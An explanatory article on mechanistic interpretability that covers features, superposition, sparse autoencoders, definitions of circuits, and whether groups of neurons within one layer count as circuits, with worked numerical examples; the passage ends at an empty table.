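# Neural circuits as groups of features within a layer: how circuits are defined and whether networks converge on similar ones

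## What are features and layers, and what does it mean for networks to converge?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure changes step by step until the function does well on examples. Nobody writes the finished function by hand, so nobody knows in advance how it arrives at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by looking inside the network. It usually explains networks in terms of circuits. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them from layer to layer. Features within a single layer can also form groups, for instance when several of them detect variations of the same thing, but a group without connecting weights is not a circuit in this sense. Separately trained networks are said to converge if they end up with the same features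 and circuits, and universality is the hypothesis that they generally do.

### A small network in numbers

A network that receives two numbers and returns the distance between them can be built from three neurons. Neurons A and B form the first layer, and each receives both inputs. A multiplies the first input by 1 and the second by −1 and adds the results, while B uses −1 and 1. These multipliers are called weights. A and B then each replace a negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU. The second layer has one neuron, C, which adds the outputs of A and B, each with a weight of 1.

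For the inputs 2 and 1, A computes 2 − 1 = 1. B computes −2 + 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0, and C returns 1. For the inputs 1 and 4, A gives 0, B gives 3 and C returns 3.

A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given input. The first layer's activations are therefore (1, 0) in one case and (0, 3) in the other, and each pair is a point in a plane. In general, a network with *d* neurons has an activation space of *d* dimensions (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*). Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and most neurons also add a constant, the bias, before the ReLU. Training begins from random weights. A number called the seed determines these weights and the run's other random choices, so a new seed gives an independent run on the same task.

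### Features as directions

Neuron A represents the amount by which the first input number exceeds the second. A property that a network represents in this way is called a feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a feature as a function that assigns one number to each input, and claimed that features correspond to directions in a layer's activation space. A direction gives each neuron a weight, and its value for an input is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Neuron A by itself is the direction (1, 0). The direction (1, −1) means "A minus B" and gives the signed difference of the two inputs, which no single neuron carries. For example, the inputs 1 and 4 produce the activations (0, 3), so A minus B is −3.

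However, nothing in the small network uses the signed difference, because C's input is A plus B. A direction can therefore be readable from the activations even if the network doesn't use it. For this reason, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count a structure in activation space as a feature only if its activation predicts the presence of some concept and changing it changes the model's behaviour accordingly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes much the same distinction, treating neurons as coordinates that come with the architecture and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses.

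There is no agreed definition beyond this. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and loosely settled on defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular. The word "reliably" also assumes that large networks agree to some extent, which matters for the question of convergence.

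The standard example of a neuron that does match a feature is the curve detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each curve detector responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation. Olah and colleagues tested this with synthetic curves, and by rotating pictures until one detector stopped firing and the detector for a neighbouring orientation started. Some features take more than one direction to represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of language models that represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions.

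### More features than neurons

Many neurons don't match a single property. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret because, if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

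The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. In an example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, a layer with two neurons represents three colours as directions 120 degrees apart: red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron therefore responds to every colour, with an activation of 1 for pure red and −0.5 for pure green or pure blue.

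A later layer can partly recover the colours. For each of the three directions, it multiplies the activations by the direction's components, adds the results, and applies a ReLU. Pure red gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU correctly turns into 1, 0, 0. Red and green together give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU leaves red and green at half strength. But all three colours at full strength cancel out to (0, 0), which makes white indistinguishable from black. A dark red (one third red) and a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) also share a point. If no more than two colours are ever present at once, every point stands for exactly one colour. Superposition depends on few features being active at a time, a condition called sparsity.

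Elhage and colleagues showed that such arrangements can emerge from training without being built in. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the networks gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours.

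A space of *d* dimensions holds only *d* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*, so larger layers have room for far more features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues consider *d* neurons representing *n* features that are either on or off and have well-spread directions. They prove that one ReLU step identifies the active features with high probability as long as their expected number is at most of the order of *d*/log *n*. A guarantee that covers every possible combination holds only up to the order of √*d* active features.

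Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. A polysemantic neuron is weak evidence for it, as a counterexample from Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a network has one on/off neuron and must predict the next word in four equally common situations, each with a different answer. If the neuron fires in one situation only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though no features are in superposition.

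### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, finding them means undoing the overlap. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of one layer after the main network's own training has ended. It has two halves. With *x* for the layer's list of activations, the encoder computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

and the decoder rebuilds the activations as

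x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here E is a matrix of weights, b and c are biases, and each dᵢ is a direction of length 1. The directions form a dictionary, usually with many more entries than the layer has neurons. An entry is called a latent, and fᵢ is the strength with which latent *i* is active. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

averaged over many inputs. The squared error rewards an accurate copy, and the sum penalises activity, so that most latents stay at zero for any one input. The constant λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but a count is flat almost everywhere, and gradient-based training needs a slope to follow. The rule that directions have length 1 closes a loophole, since the SAE could otherwise shrink every fᵢ and stretch the directions to compensate. A popular variant, the top-*k* SAE, does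 without the penalty and simply keeps the *k* largest strengths.

For the colour layer, an SAE would ideally learn three latents whose directions are the three arrows. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation samples from a layer of 512 neurons. Their training objective, like the one above, has no term for how the main network later uses its activations. A latent is therefore only a candidate for a feature, and a somewhat unreliable one, because SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different latents for the same layer.

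### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position. This list is the residual stream. *Tracr* (2023) describes it as a kind of memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones. Each layer adds to the stream twice:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

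h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. It scores how well a "query" from one position matches the "keys" at others, turns the scores into proportions that sum to 1, and adds to that position a mixture of the others' contents in those proportions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It is a two-layer network much like the one with neurons A, B and C, but far wider.

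"Neurons" in a transformer usually means those in the middle of the MLP, where a ReLU or similar function acts on each neuron separately. This encourages features to align with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, because one could rotate all its directions, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get a model that behaves identically. It therefore makes little sense to ask what the seventeenth number in the residual stream represents, or to expect it to represent the same thing in two models.

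### What could recur

Olah and colleagues stated the universality hypothesis as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traces the idea to earlier work by Li and colleagues, who found that many neurons correlate highly with neurons in retrained versions of the same model. Olah and colleagues said their own evidence was anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, in four image networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also warned against relying on correlation, since a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would respond to much the same photographs despite being different features.

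If we swap neurons A and B in the distance network, or double the weights into A and halve the weight from A to C, the weights change but the features and every output stay the same. So we shouldn't expect networks to converge on exactly the same weights, but weaker agreement is possible. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the weights of about 500 Vision Transformers, a kind of image model, share a low-dimensional subspace, as do the weights of 50 LLaMA3-8B language models. Weights can still differ considerably within a shared subspace.

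Two networks agree in *features* if they represent the same properties, regardless of where. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, from a two-layer transformer and the small language model Pythia-70m, that networks trained from two different seeds learn the same features in the sense that some rotation makes their directions match. Networks with the same features can still differ in the *relations among features*. Suppose two networks store the same four features in two dimensions as opposite pairs. One might put red opposite green and the other red opposite blue. The two networks then have different features interfering with each other, and no rotation turns one layout into the other.

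The *algorithm* can vary as well. If the inputs are never negative, a network can also find the distance between them with three neurons in its first layer. One is A, as before, and the other two copy the inputs. The output neuron takes twice A, subtracts the first copy and adds the second. For 1 and 4 this gives 0 − 1 + 4 = 3, and no neuron corresponds to B. We can therefore infer very little about how two networks work inside from the fact that they behave identically.

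Networks can also use the same algorithm with different features, which led Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, to split the universality hypothesis in two. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that the solutions share common principles, but that the features and circuits implementing them are to some degree arbitrary in any given model. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine elements of finite groups (for instance, to find the single reordering of five objects that matches two reorderings done in turn). The networks consistently used one general algorithm, but the number and choice of mathematical building blocks varied with the random seed. Chughtai and colleagues considered this compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

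Later authors do not all draw the boundary in the same place. For Barez and colleagues, strong universality means that internal representations approach a shared form, while weak universality concerns algorithms and recurring patterns of computation. The conditions also differ. The 2020 statement covered different models *and* different tasks, whereas Bereska and Gavves limit even the strong form to models with similar tasks, data and training techniques. According to *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), studies that seem to contradict each other often differ drastically in scope and in what they would count as equivalent. If one study finds the same algorithm in a set of networks and another finds different features in each of them, both findings may be correct.

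## How is a circuit defined, and can it lie within one layer?

The standard, cross-layer definition of a circuit dates from 2020. Later authors have changed what counts as a node and how to measure an edge, but they still describe a circuit as nodes and the edges between them. Some researchers studying small networks that do arithmetic also use the word for a group of neurons in one layer. In a feedforward network, neurons in the same layer have no weights between them, so such a group has to be defined by something other than connections among its neurons.

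### The 2020 definition

In the glossary of *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network, meaning a selection of its parts and the links among them. The nodes are neurons or directions. Two nodes have an edge between them if they are in adjacent layers. Between two neurons, the edge weight is simply the network's own weight. Between a direction n₁ in the earlier layer and a direction n₂ in the later one, it is

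n₁Wn₂ᵀ

W is the table of weights between the two layers, with a row for each earlier neuron and a column for each later neuron. The ᵀ turns n₂ from a row into a column, so the result is a single number.

Suppose the distance network has another neuron, D, next to C in its second layer. C adds A and B, and D takes A minus B. A's row in W is then (1, 1) and B's row is (1, −1). For n₁ we take (1, −1), the signed difference "A minus B". Multiplying by W gives

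n₁W = (1 × 1 + (−1) × 1, 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) = (0, 2)

The edge from the signed difference to C is therefore 0, which quantifies the earlier observation that C does not use the signed difference. The edge to D is 2. For the direction (0.5, 0.5), which averages C and D, the edge is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. This means that if A rises by 1 and B falls by 1, the input to C stays the same, the input to D rises by 2, and the average of the two inputs rises by 1.

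Doubling n₁ doubles the edge, so we can only compare edges if the directions have a fixed length. The formula also leaves out the ReLU that follows, so D's input can rise by 2 without changing D's activation if the input starts well below zero.

In an image network such as InceptionV1, one feature connects to another at several relative positions, so each edge in the circuit is a small grid of weights. Between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation, the grid is 5 by 5. Olah and colleagues found positive weights laid out along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The weights from early detectors of the opposite orientation were inhibitory. The later neuron thus responds to a chain of short curve pieces, each tangent to the larger curve. To check this interpretation, Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand to match it, and the resulting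 detectors behaved much like the originals.

Even here the adjacency rule was not completely strict. Many of the curve neurons come after an intermediate step that reduces the layer to fewer channels. Olah and colleagues multiplied together the weights on either side of that step and ignored the ReLU in between.

### From neurons to attention heads and latents

Transformers make the adjacency rule hard to keep because every component adds its output to the residual stream. A head in layer 9 can use what a head in layer 2 wrote there, even if nothing in between processed it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers therefore broadened the definition of a node from features to the outputs of whole components, such as attention heads. In the review's example, a text contains the name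 "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" appears again later. One head records at the position of "urs" that the previous token was "D". A head in a later layer uses this record to find the position and promotes "urs" as the next token. The two heads' outputs are the nodes, and the edge is the information that passes from the first head to the second through the residual stream.

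Barez and colleagues give a formal definition that covers both kinds of node. For a fixed computation, the model's computational graph G is directed (every edge has a start and an end) and acyclic (no path leads back to where it began). A circuit is a subgraph C ⊆ G. Its nodes are computational components, such as an attention step or an MLP, or representational units, such as features. Its edges are directed connections that represent a flow or transformation of information. This definition drops the adjacency rule, but heads in the same layer still have no edge between them, because they all receive the same residual stream and the model adds their outputs.

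Barez and colleagues also use a broader term, "mechanism", for whatever organisation of activations, units and transformations produces a behaviour. A circuit is one way to describe a mechanism, so a group of neurons in one layer could be part of a mechanism without being a circuit.

A third kind of node is the SAE latent. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, quotes the 2020 definition word for word but replaces its neurons with SAE features. Bozoukov also finds edges by ablation, removing a feature's contribution and looking for the largest change in the next layer, so an edge is a measured effect rather than a weight read off the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls circuits made of latents "feature circuits". For the language model Gemma-2-2B, one SAE for each of the 26 layers gives 425,984 possible nodes. Only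 10,700 to 31,100 of these receive a nonzero score on any one example, since a latent can score only if its activation differs between the original prompt and an altered version. On the same prompts, the SAEs leave 6% to 53% of the variance in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer, so some of the computation may not pass through any node.

The most developed definition with latents as nodes is the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, construct for one prompt at a time. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the model's MLPs. Each of its features receives input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A graph has four types of node: the features active on the prompt, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the errors of the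 imitation, and the scores of possible next tokens. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source on this prompt. The factor w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from *s* to *t*, both directly through the residual stream and by way of attention heads. If the source has an activation of 3 and w is 0.5, the edge is 1.5. On a prompt that doesn't activate the source there is no edge. An edge in the 2020 sense, by contrast, is the same for every input.

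To make the routes linear, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the model's normalisation factors fixed at the values they had on the prompt. A feature's input is then the sum of its incoming edges, apart from constant terms. The formula for w has a term for each layer from the layer of *s* up to, but not including, the layer of *t*. If *s* and *t* are in the same layer, the sum has no terms and the edge is zero. Two features in one layer therefore still can't be connected, even though this definition is very different from one based on neurons and raw weights.

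How much of a graph counts as "the circuit" is partly a matter of choice. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing 20% of the explained behaviour. When researchers look for the circuit behind a capability instead of a single prompt, what it includes depends on the examples used to represent the capability. In the forum discussion *What is a circuit?*, one reply to a question about how crisp circuits are is "Generally, not crisp." This is a weakness of the concept, but it concerns which nodes and edges to keep and gives no reason to expect edges where the network has no connections.

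### What can tie the units of one layer together

One candidate is a group of units that do the same thing at different settings, like curve detectors for different orientations. Olah and colleagues call such a set of features a "family". *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that many neurons in image networks are slightly transformed versions of one basic feature. But grouping features into a family only describes what they respond to, not how the network produces these responses or whether anything later in the network uses them together. The curve detectors in one layer are a family, whereas the curve circuit consists of two such families and the weights between them. These weights rotate with the orientation of the detectors, which we can't see by looking at either family alone.

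Units can also belong together because they share inputs or outputs. Ameisen and colleagues use this as one basis for grouping features into what they call supernodes. They gave a model the phrase "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters on this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues group them into one supernode. On a prompt about capital letters, the three features might well belong in different groups.

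They did the grouping by hand, after finding that no automated method covered all the groupings they needed. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) has since proposed an automatic method. On a prompt where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin, the method produced supernodes similar to those people had made. But the features in a supernode can come from different layers. Ameisen and colleagues generally want them to promote each other, which features in the same layer can't do directly.

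In an ordinary layer, every neuron receives all the inputs and sends its output to every neuron of the next layer, so grouping neurons by shared wiring requires a cut-off for how strong a weight must be to count. The groups then depend on that cut-off. Shared wiring also leaves out how the members' contributions combine. A and B share both inputs and the output C, but an exact copy of A would share them too and add no new information.

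Co-activation, the tendency of two units to be active on the same inputs, is much easier to measure. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) uses it to define edges. For each pair of attention heads, the method counts how often a given code (an active latent) in one head occurs together with a given code in the other, separately for positive and negative examples of a task. This count is the same in both directions, so it can't show which unit affects which, or whether both merely respond to the same thing in the input. Co-activation can also miss units that work together. For example, C needs both A and B, but A and B are never active at the same time because each is zero whenever the other is positive.

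Ameisen and colleagues use co-activation more cautiously, as a correction to weights. In a model with millions of features, nearly all pairs in different layers have some nonzero weight between them, even if they are never active together and the weight never has any effect. To filter out this interference, they multiply the weight V between an earlier feature *i* and a later feature *j* by a factor:

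E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ] × V

E is the average over many inputs. If both features are either on or off, the factor is the fraction of inputs activating *j* that also activate *i*. The correction isn't perfect, because some extremely small weights come out as strong connections. But the product still includes V, which is zero for two features in the same layer, so the product is zero however often they occur together.

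The last candidate is geometry. The circle of weekdays in some language models shows which days are close to each other, but later layers may not use it. A shape may also not reflect a relation in the data. For example, the pentagon in the toy models of superposition arose only because the model had to represent five features in two dimensions.

### Real connections inside a layer

Recurrent networks are an exception to the rule that units in one layer have no connections. They apply the same layer again and again, for example once for each word of a text, and the layer receives its own previous activations as well as the new input:

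hₜ = ReLU(xₜW + hₜ₋₁U)

The matrix U contains the weights between neurons in the layer. If the weights between the first and second neurons are −1 in both directions, activity in either one suppresses the other at the next time step. These two neurons form a circuit within one layer, since they are nodes joined by weighted edges. We can also draw the layer once for each time step, with edges from each copy to the next. This graph is acyclic, as Barez and colleagues require, but the circuit then runs across layers.

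The other exception is the attention head. Researchers divide a head into a query-key (QK) circuit, which determines how much attention each position pays to the others, and an output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head moves when it attends. Write h for the residual stream at the position that attends and h′ for the stream at a position it may attend to, both as columns of numbers. The head computes a query W_Q h and a key W_K h′, and their match is

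hᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)h′

before a rescaling by a constant. This has the same form as n₁Wn₂ᵀ: a matrix between two directions gives a number. But both directions now belong to the residual stream at the same depth, at positions that usually differ. Suppose the first direction stands for "this token is D" and the second for "the previous token was D". If W_QᵀW_K has a 3 in its first row and second column and zeros elsewhere, a position where the current token is D gives a score of 3 to every position that follows a D. Features in the same layer thus have a real, learned weight between them.

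The OV circuit's matrix, W_OW_V, maps the contents of the attended position to what the head adds to the residual stream. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* uses the OV circuits of heads that continue repeated text to conclude that these heads write roughly the embedding of the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The edges of an attribution graph include such OV effects but omit QK circuits, because the attention patterns are held fixed. The graph therefore shows that information moved between positions but not why. In the acronym example, "National" has hardly any influence on the output, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, where their method can't detect it.

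So a circuit can lie inside one *transformer* layer, because the layer has several steps with weights between them. A QK circuit has a score as its output, and an OV circuit has an input direction and an output direction. An MLP can also contain a circuit if we count the weights into and out of its neurons. But the neurons in the middle of the MLP, which are the ones people usually group, have no connections to each other.

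### Is a within-layer group a circuit?

No general definition of a circuit as a group within one layer seems to be in use. The closest wording comes from research on modular addition, where sums start again at zero after a fixed number, like hours on a clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues loosely describe circuits as "sub-structures" of models and adopt an earlier convention that "each frequency f is associated with a circuit". They group all the neurons in a layer that respond to the inputs with the same frequency and study them as one entity. However, they also describe a circuit as having stages across layers, so the neurons in any one layer would be a stage of the circuit and not the whole of it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also refers to "frequency-specific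 circuits", but uses "clusters" for the neurons of one frequency that work together.

The case for using "circuit" within a layer is that a group of neurons often performs a computation when none of them does so alone. Neuron A gives the distance only when the first number is larger, and B only when the second is, but together they cover every case. Ameisen and colleagues make a more general argument. Suppose a neuron receives a contribution from each of two numbers and should fire exactly when they add up to 5. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain the same four contributions. If the first two inputs are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive, so the neuron also fires for a sum of 4 or 6. A single neuron therefore can't detect the sum in one step, and the network has to combine several.

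Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, provide the strongest example. They studied small transformers trained to add *a* and *b* modulo 59, and asked how the MLP arrives at a high score for the correct answer *c*. Each neuron has a phase φ, an angle that determines for which sums it is most active. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons of one frequency *k* together approximate the integral

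∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c))

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when *c* equals *a* + *b*. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, and a rectangle by itself says nothing about which answer is correct. The group is clearly the natural unit here. Ablation can also single out a group in a large model. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a Llama model kept a high accuracy when only 28 neurons of one MLP layer, 0.2% of the total, remained active there, and lost much of it when those 28 were set to zero.

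The argument against calling a group within one layer a circuit is that the group doesn't determine what the network computes. If we change C's weights from 1 and 1 to 1 and −1 and remove its ReLU, the output becomes the signed difference of the inputs, although A and B have the same activations as before. The integral also depends on the weights after the group. Its ReLU term is the neuron's activation, but the term with 2φ comes from the neuron's output weights, whose phase is twice that of the input. If the output phase were φ instead, the integral would be (π/2) cos(k(a+b)/2 − kc), which peaks when *c* is half of *a* + *b*, so the same neurons with the same activations would contribute most to a wrong answer. The objection also applies to the ablation in Llama, because the 28 neurons kept their input and output weights and the rest of the model remained in place.

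A group of neurons without its inputs and outputs is therefore a representation. Chughtai and colleagues make the same distinction in their work on group operations, where the features are the mathematical representations a network has learned and the circuits are how its weights manipulate them. *Circuits in Superposition 2* estimates that the number of small circuits a network can run in superposition grows only with the square of a layer's width, up to logarithmic factors, while the number of features the layer can store grows exponentially. Doubling the width would thus roughly quadruple the number of possible circuits but square the number of possible features, so most of the features a wide layer could store would have no circuit of their own.

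Single neurons are often too small a unit, which is a reason to treat a group of them as one node, as in a supernode, but not to call the group itself a circuit. The group becomes a circuit in the standard sense when we add the weights into and out of it, because these weights connect it to other steps of the computation. "Within-layer group" is the clearer name for the neurons alone.

Finding the same groups of features in two networks would not show that they converged on the same circuit, because both could contain A and B while one computes a distance and the other a signed difference. Olah and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which is to find analogous features in several layers of multiple models and then show that the same weight structure forms between them in each model.

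## What groups of features have been found within a layer, and do they do anything?

Researchers have found groups of related features in both image networks and language models. In image networks, the evidence comes mostly from what the neurons respond to and from the weights between them. In language models, researchers have also switched off whole groups or replaced one group with another, which changed the answers in predictable ways. They have done this with sets of co-active SAE latents for countries, a circle that represents the days of the week, and 28 neurons that add numbers. The country sets span many layers, so only the circle and the 28 neurons are groups within a single layer.

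### Families of rotated detectors

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in ten orientations. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* describes the relation among such copies as equivariance, which means that transforming the input has the same effect as rearranging the neurons:

f(gx) = g f(x)

Here x is a piece of an image, f(x) is the list of the ten detectors' activations, and g is a rotation by 36 degrees. g rotates the image on the left side of the equation and moves every activation one place along the list on the right side. If a curve gives the third detector an activation of 8, the same curve rotated by 36 degrees should give the fourth detector an activation of 8. This is only approximately true in InceptionV1.

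Line detectors form a similar family, but their orientations repeat every 180 degrees because a line rotated that far looks the same. Other families contain features that differ in hue or are mirror images, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right. Copies of a feature at different sizes are usually in different layers, so a family doesn't always lie within one layer.

The weights have the same symmetry. If T turns each detector into its rotated copy, then

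W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b))

so the weight between two curve detectors is about the same as the weight between their rotated copies. Later neurons also combine members of a family. For instance, a circle detector receives input from curve detectors in many orientations. This is better evidence that the network uses the family together than the similarity of the detectors alone.

To check that they had identified these features correctly, Olah and his co-authors trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it learned rotated curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for the direction of fur. The architecture guaranteed the copies, so the experiment is informative only about which features the network learned to copy. According to *Curve Circuits* (2021), the hand-built curve detectors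 described earlier match the originals across a range of radii and orientations, but this doesn't show what the rest of the network would lose without the curve detector family.

Finding a family takes a lot of manual searching, and some families are missing rotated copies. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) describes the earlier examples of learned equivariant features as qualitative. Such features still seem common, because Distill, the online journal that published the work on InceptionV1, reports curve detectors in every vision model its contributors explored in detail.

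### Specialised branches

Some networks divide a layer into branches, which can't use each other's outputs until a later layer combines them. AlexNet's designers split its first two layers to train it on two graphics processors. They noticed that the first layer's black-and-white edge detectors had formed in one branch and its colour detectors in the other. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found the same separation when they retrained AlexNet, trained other split architectures or used a different set of photographs.

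They found an even clearer case in InceptionV1, where most layers have four branches. One layer has 480 neurons, 96 of which belong to a branch whose neurons each look at a 5-by-5 patch of the previous layer. All 30 of the layer's curve-related features are in this branch. If each feature independently had a 96 in 480 chance of being there, the probability of finding all 30 there would be about 0.2³⁰, or 1 in 10²¹. In the layer before, the 5-by-5 branch has only 32 of the 256 neurons but contains all nine detectors for black-and-white next to colour.

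These probabilities rule out luck, but not the possibility that curves need a larger patch than the other branches offer. Voss and colleagues point out that the two 5-by-5 branches specialise in different things despite having the same patch size. They attribute the specialisation to a feedback loop in training, in which the first half of a branch learns features that are useful to the second half, and the second half becomes more likely to use the features the first half supplies.

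Groups may exist even in layers without branches. InceptionV1's first two layers, unlike most of its later ones, are not split into branches. Voss and colleagues took the weights between these two layers, ignored their signs, and looked for the main patterns in how the neurons connect. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to separate fine from coarse detail. This suggested that a first layer with four branches would divide by both properties. When they trained such a network, two branches had mostly black-and-white features and two had colour features, and within each pair one branch had finer detail than the other.

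The successful prediction is good evidence that the groups reflect how the network connects its features. But the prediction was about where features end up during training. Voss and colleagues didn't switch off a branch in a trained network to see what errors resulted.

Bozoukov extended the search to five later layers of InceptionV1, where polysemantic neurons make it hard to sort neurons by type. He trained a top-*k* SAE on each whole layer, with 32 latents active at a time, and measured how much of a latent's direction lay on each branch's neurons. In one layer, the latents for animal parts had roughly 40% to 60% of their direction in the 5-by-5 branch. An earlier 5-by-5 branch favoured animals facing left or right, and later ones favoured particular species. This is much weaker specialisation than 30 curve features out of 30, because around half of each animal-part feature lies outside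 the branch. Bozoukov also gives examples instead of a full count, and his measure shows where a feature is but not what the branch contributes to the classification.

### How the data can produce co-activation

Language models have no comparable branches, and looking through their features by hand is impractical. An automated search can easily find groups of features that activate together, but the model may not use those features together.

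Two neurons in the same layer can be correlated entirely because of what people write, even if neither affects the other and no later layer needs to combine them. Suppose one neuron responds to the word "China" and another to "Beijing", and that out of 1,000 passages of text, 40 mention China, 20 mention Beijing and 16 mention both. If the words were unrelated, we would expect both neurons to be active on 0.8 passages (1,000 × 0.04 × 0.02). Instead, both are active on 16, and their correlation is 0.55.

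Neurons within a layer aren't connected to each other, so they can only be active together because of something earlier, such as the text or a shared input. Their co-activity therefore doesn't show that the network uses them as a group. To find that out, we have to change the group and look at the output.

### Components built from co-active latents

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, did both. They worked mainly with the language model Gemma 2 2B, for which SAEs with 16,384 latents per layer already existed. They start from one prompt, for example one that states the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia and then asks for the capital of China. From this they build a graph in four steps:

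1. In each layer, they keep every latent that is among the five most active at some token of the prompt.
2. They compare each layer's latents with those of the next layer, and draw an edge if the correlation between two latents' activations across the prompt's tokens is above 0.9.
3. They remove latents that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text, since these are usually too general to interpret, and then any latents without edges.
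4. They split what remains into connected components. Two latents belong to the same component if a path of edges leads from one to the other, regardless of the edges' direction.

The graph by itself is weak evidence, even with a correlation of 0.9, because a prompt like this has only a few dozen tokens. Two latents that are active only on the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, even if one represents the country and the other porcelain.

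Deng and colleagues next ablated each component and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Usually two or three components had a far larger effect than the others. They then decided by hand which of these represented the country and which represented the relation, such as "capital of". The available descriptions of individual latents were little help, as none of the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. For countries, they kept only the parts that recurred across contexts. The China component, for instance, is the part shared by the components from questions about China's capital, currency and language.

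Before any ablation, Gemma gives "Beijing" a 97% probability as the capital of China. Without the China component, the top answers are Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%), so the model still names a capital, but the wrong one. Without the capital component, Beijing drops to 6.4%, and "the" and "China" become more likely than any city.

They also tried to steer the model to a different answer by ablating one component and amplifying another, which means raising its latents by some proportion of their highest observed activation. For these tests they worded the questions differently from the prompts behind the graphs. When they replaced China with Nigeria in a question about China's language, the most likely answer was "English", at 71%. When they also replaced the relation, a question about China's currency produced "Abuja" with a probability of 70%. The average success rates varied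 considerably between tasks:

| Task | Country or word replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
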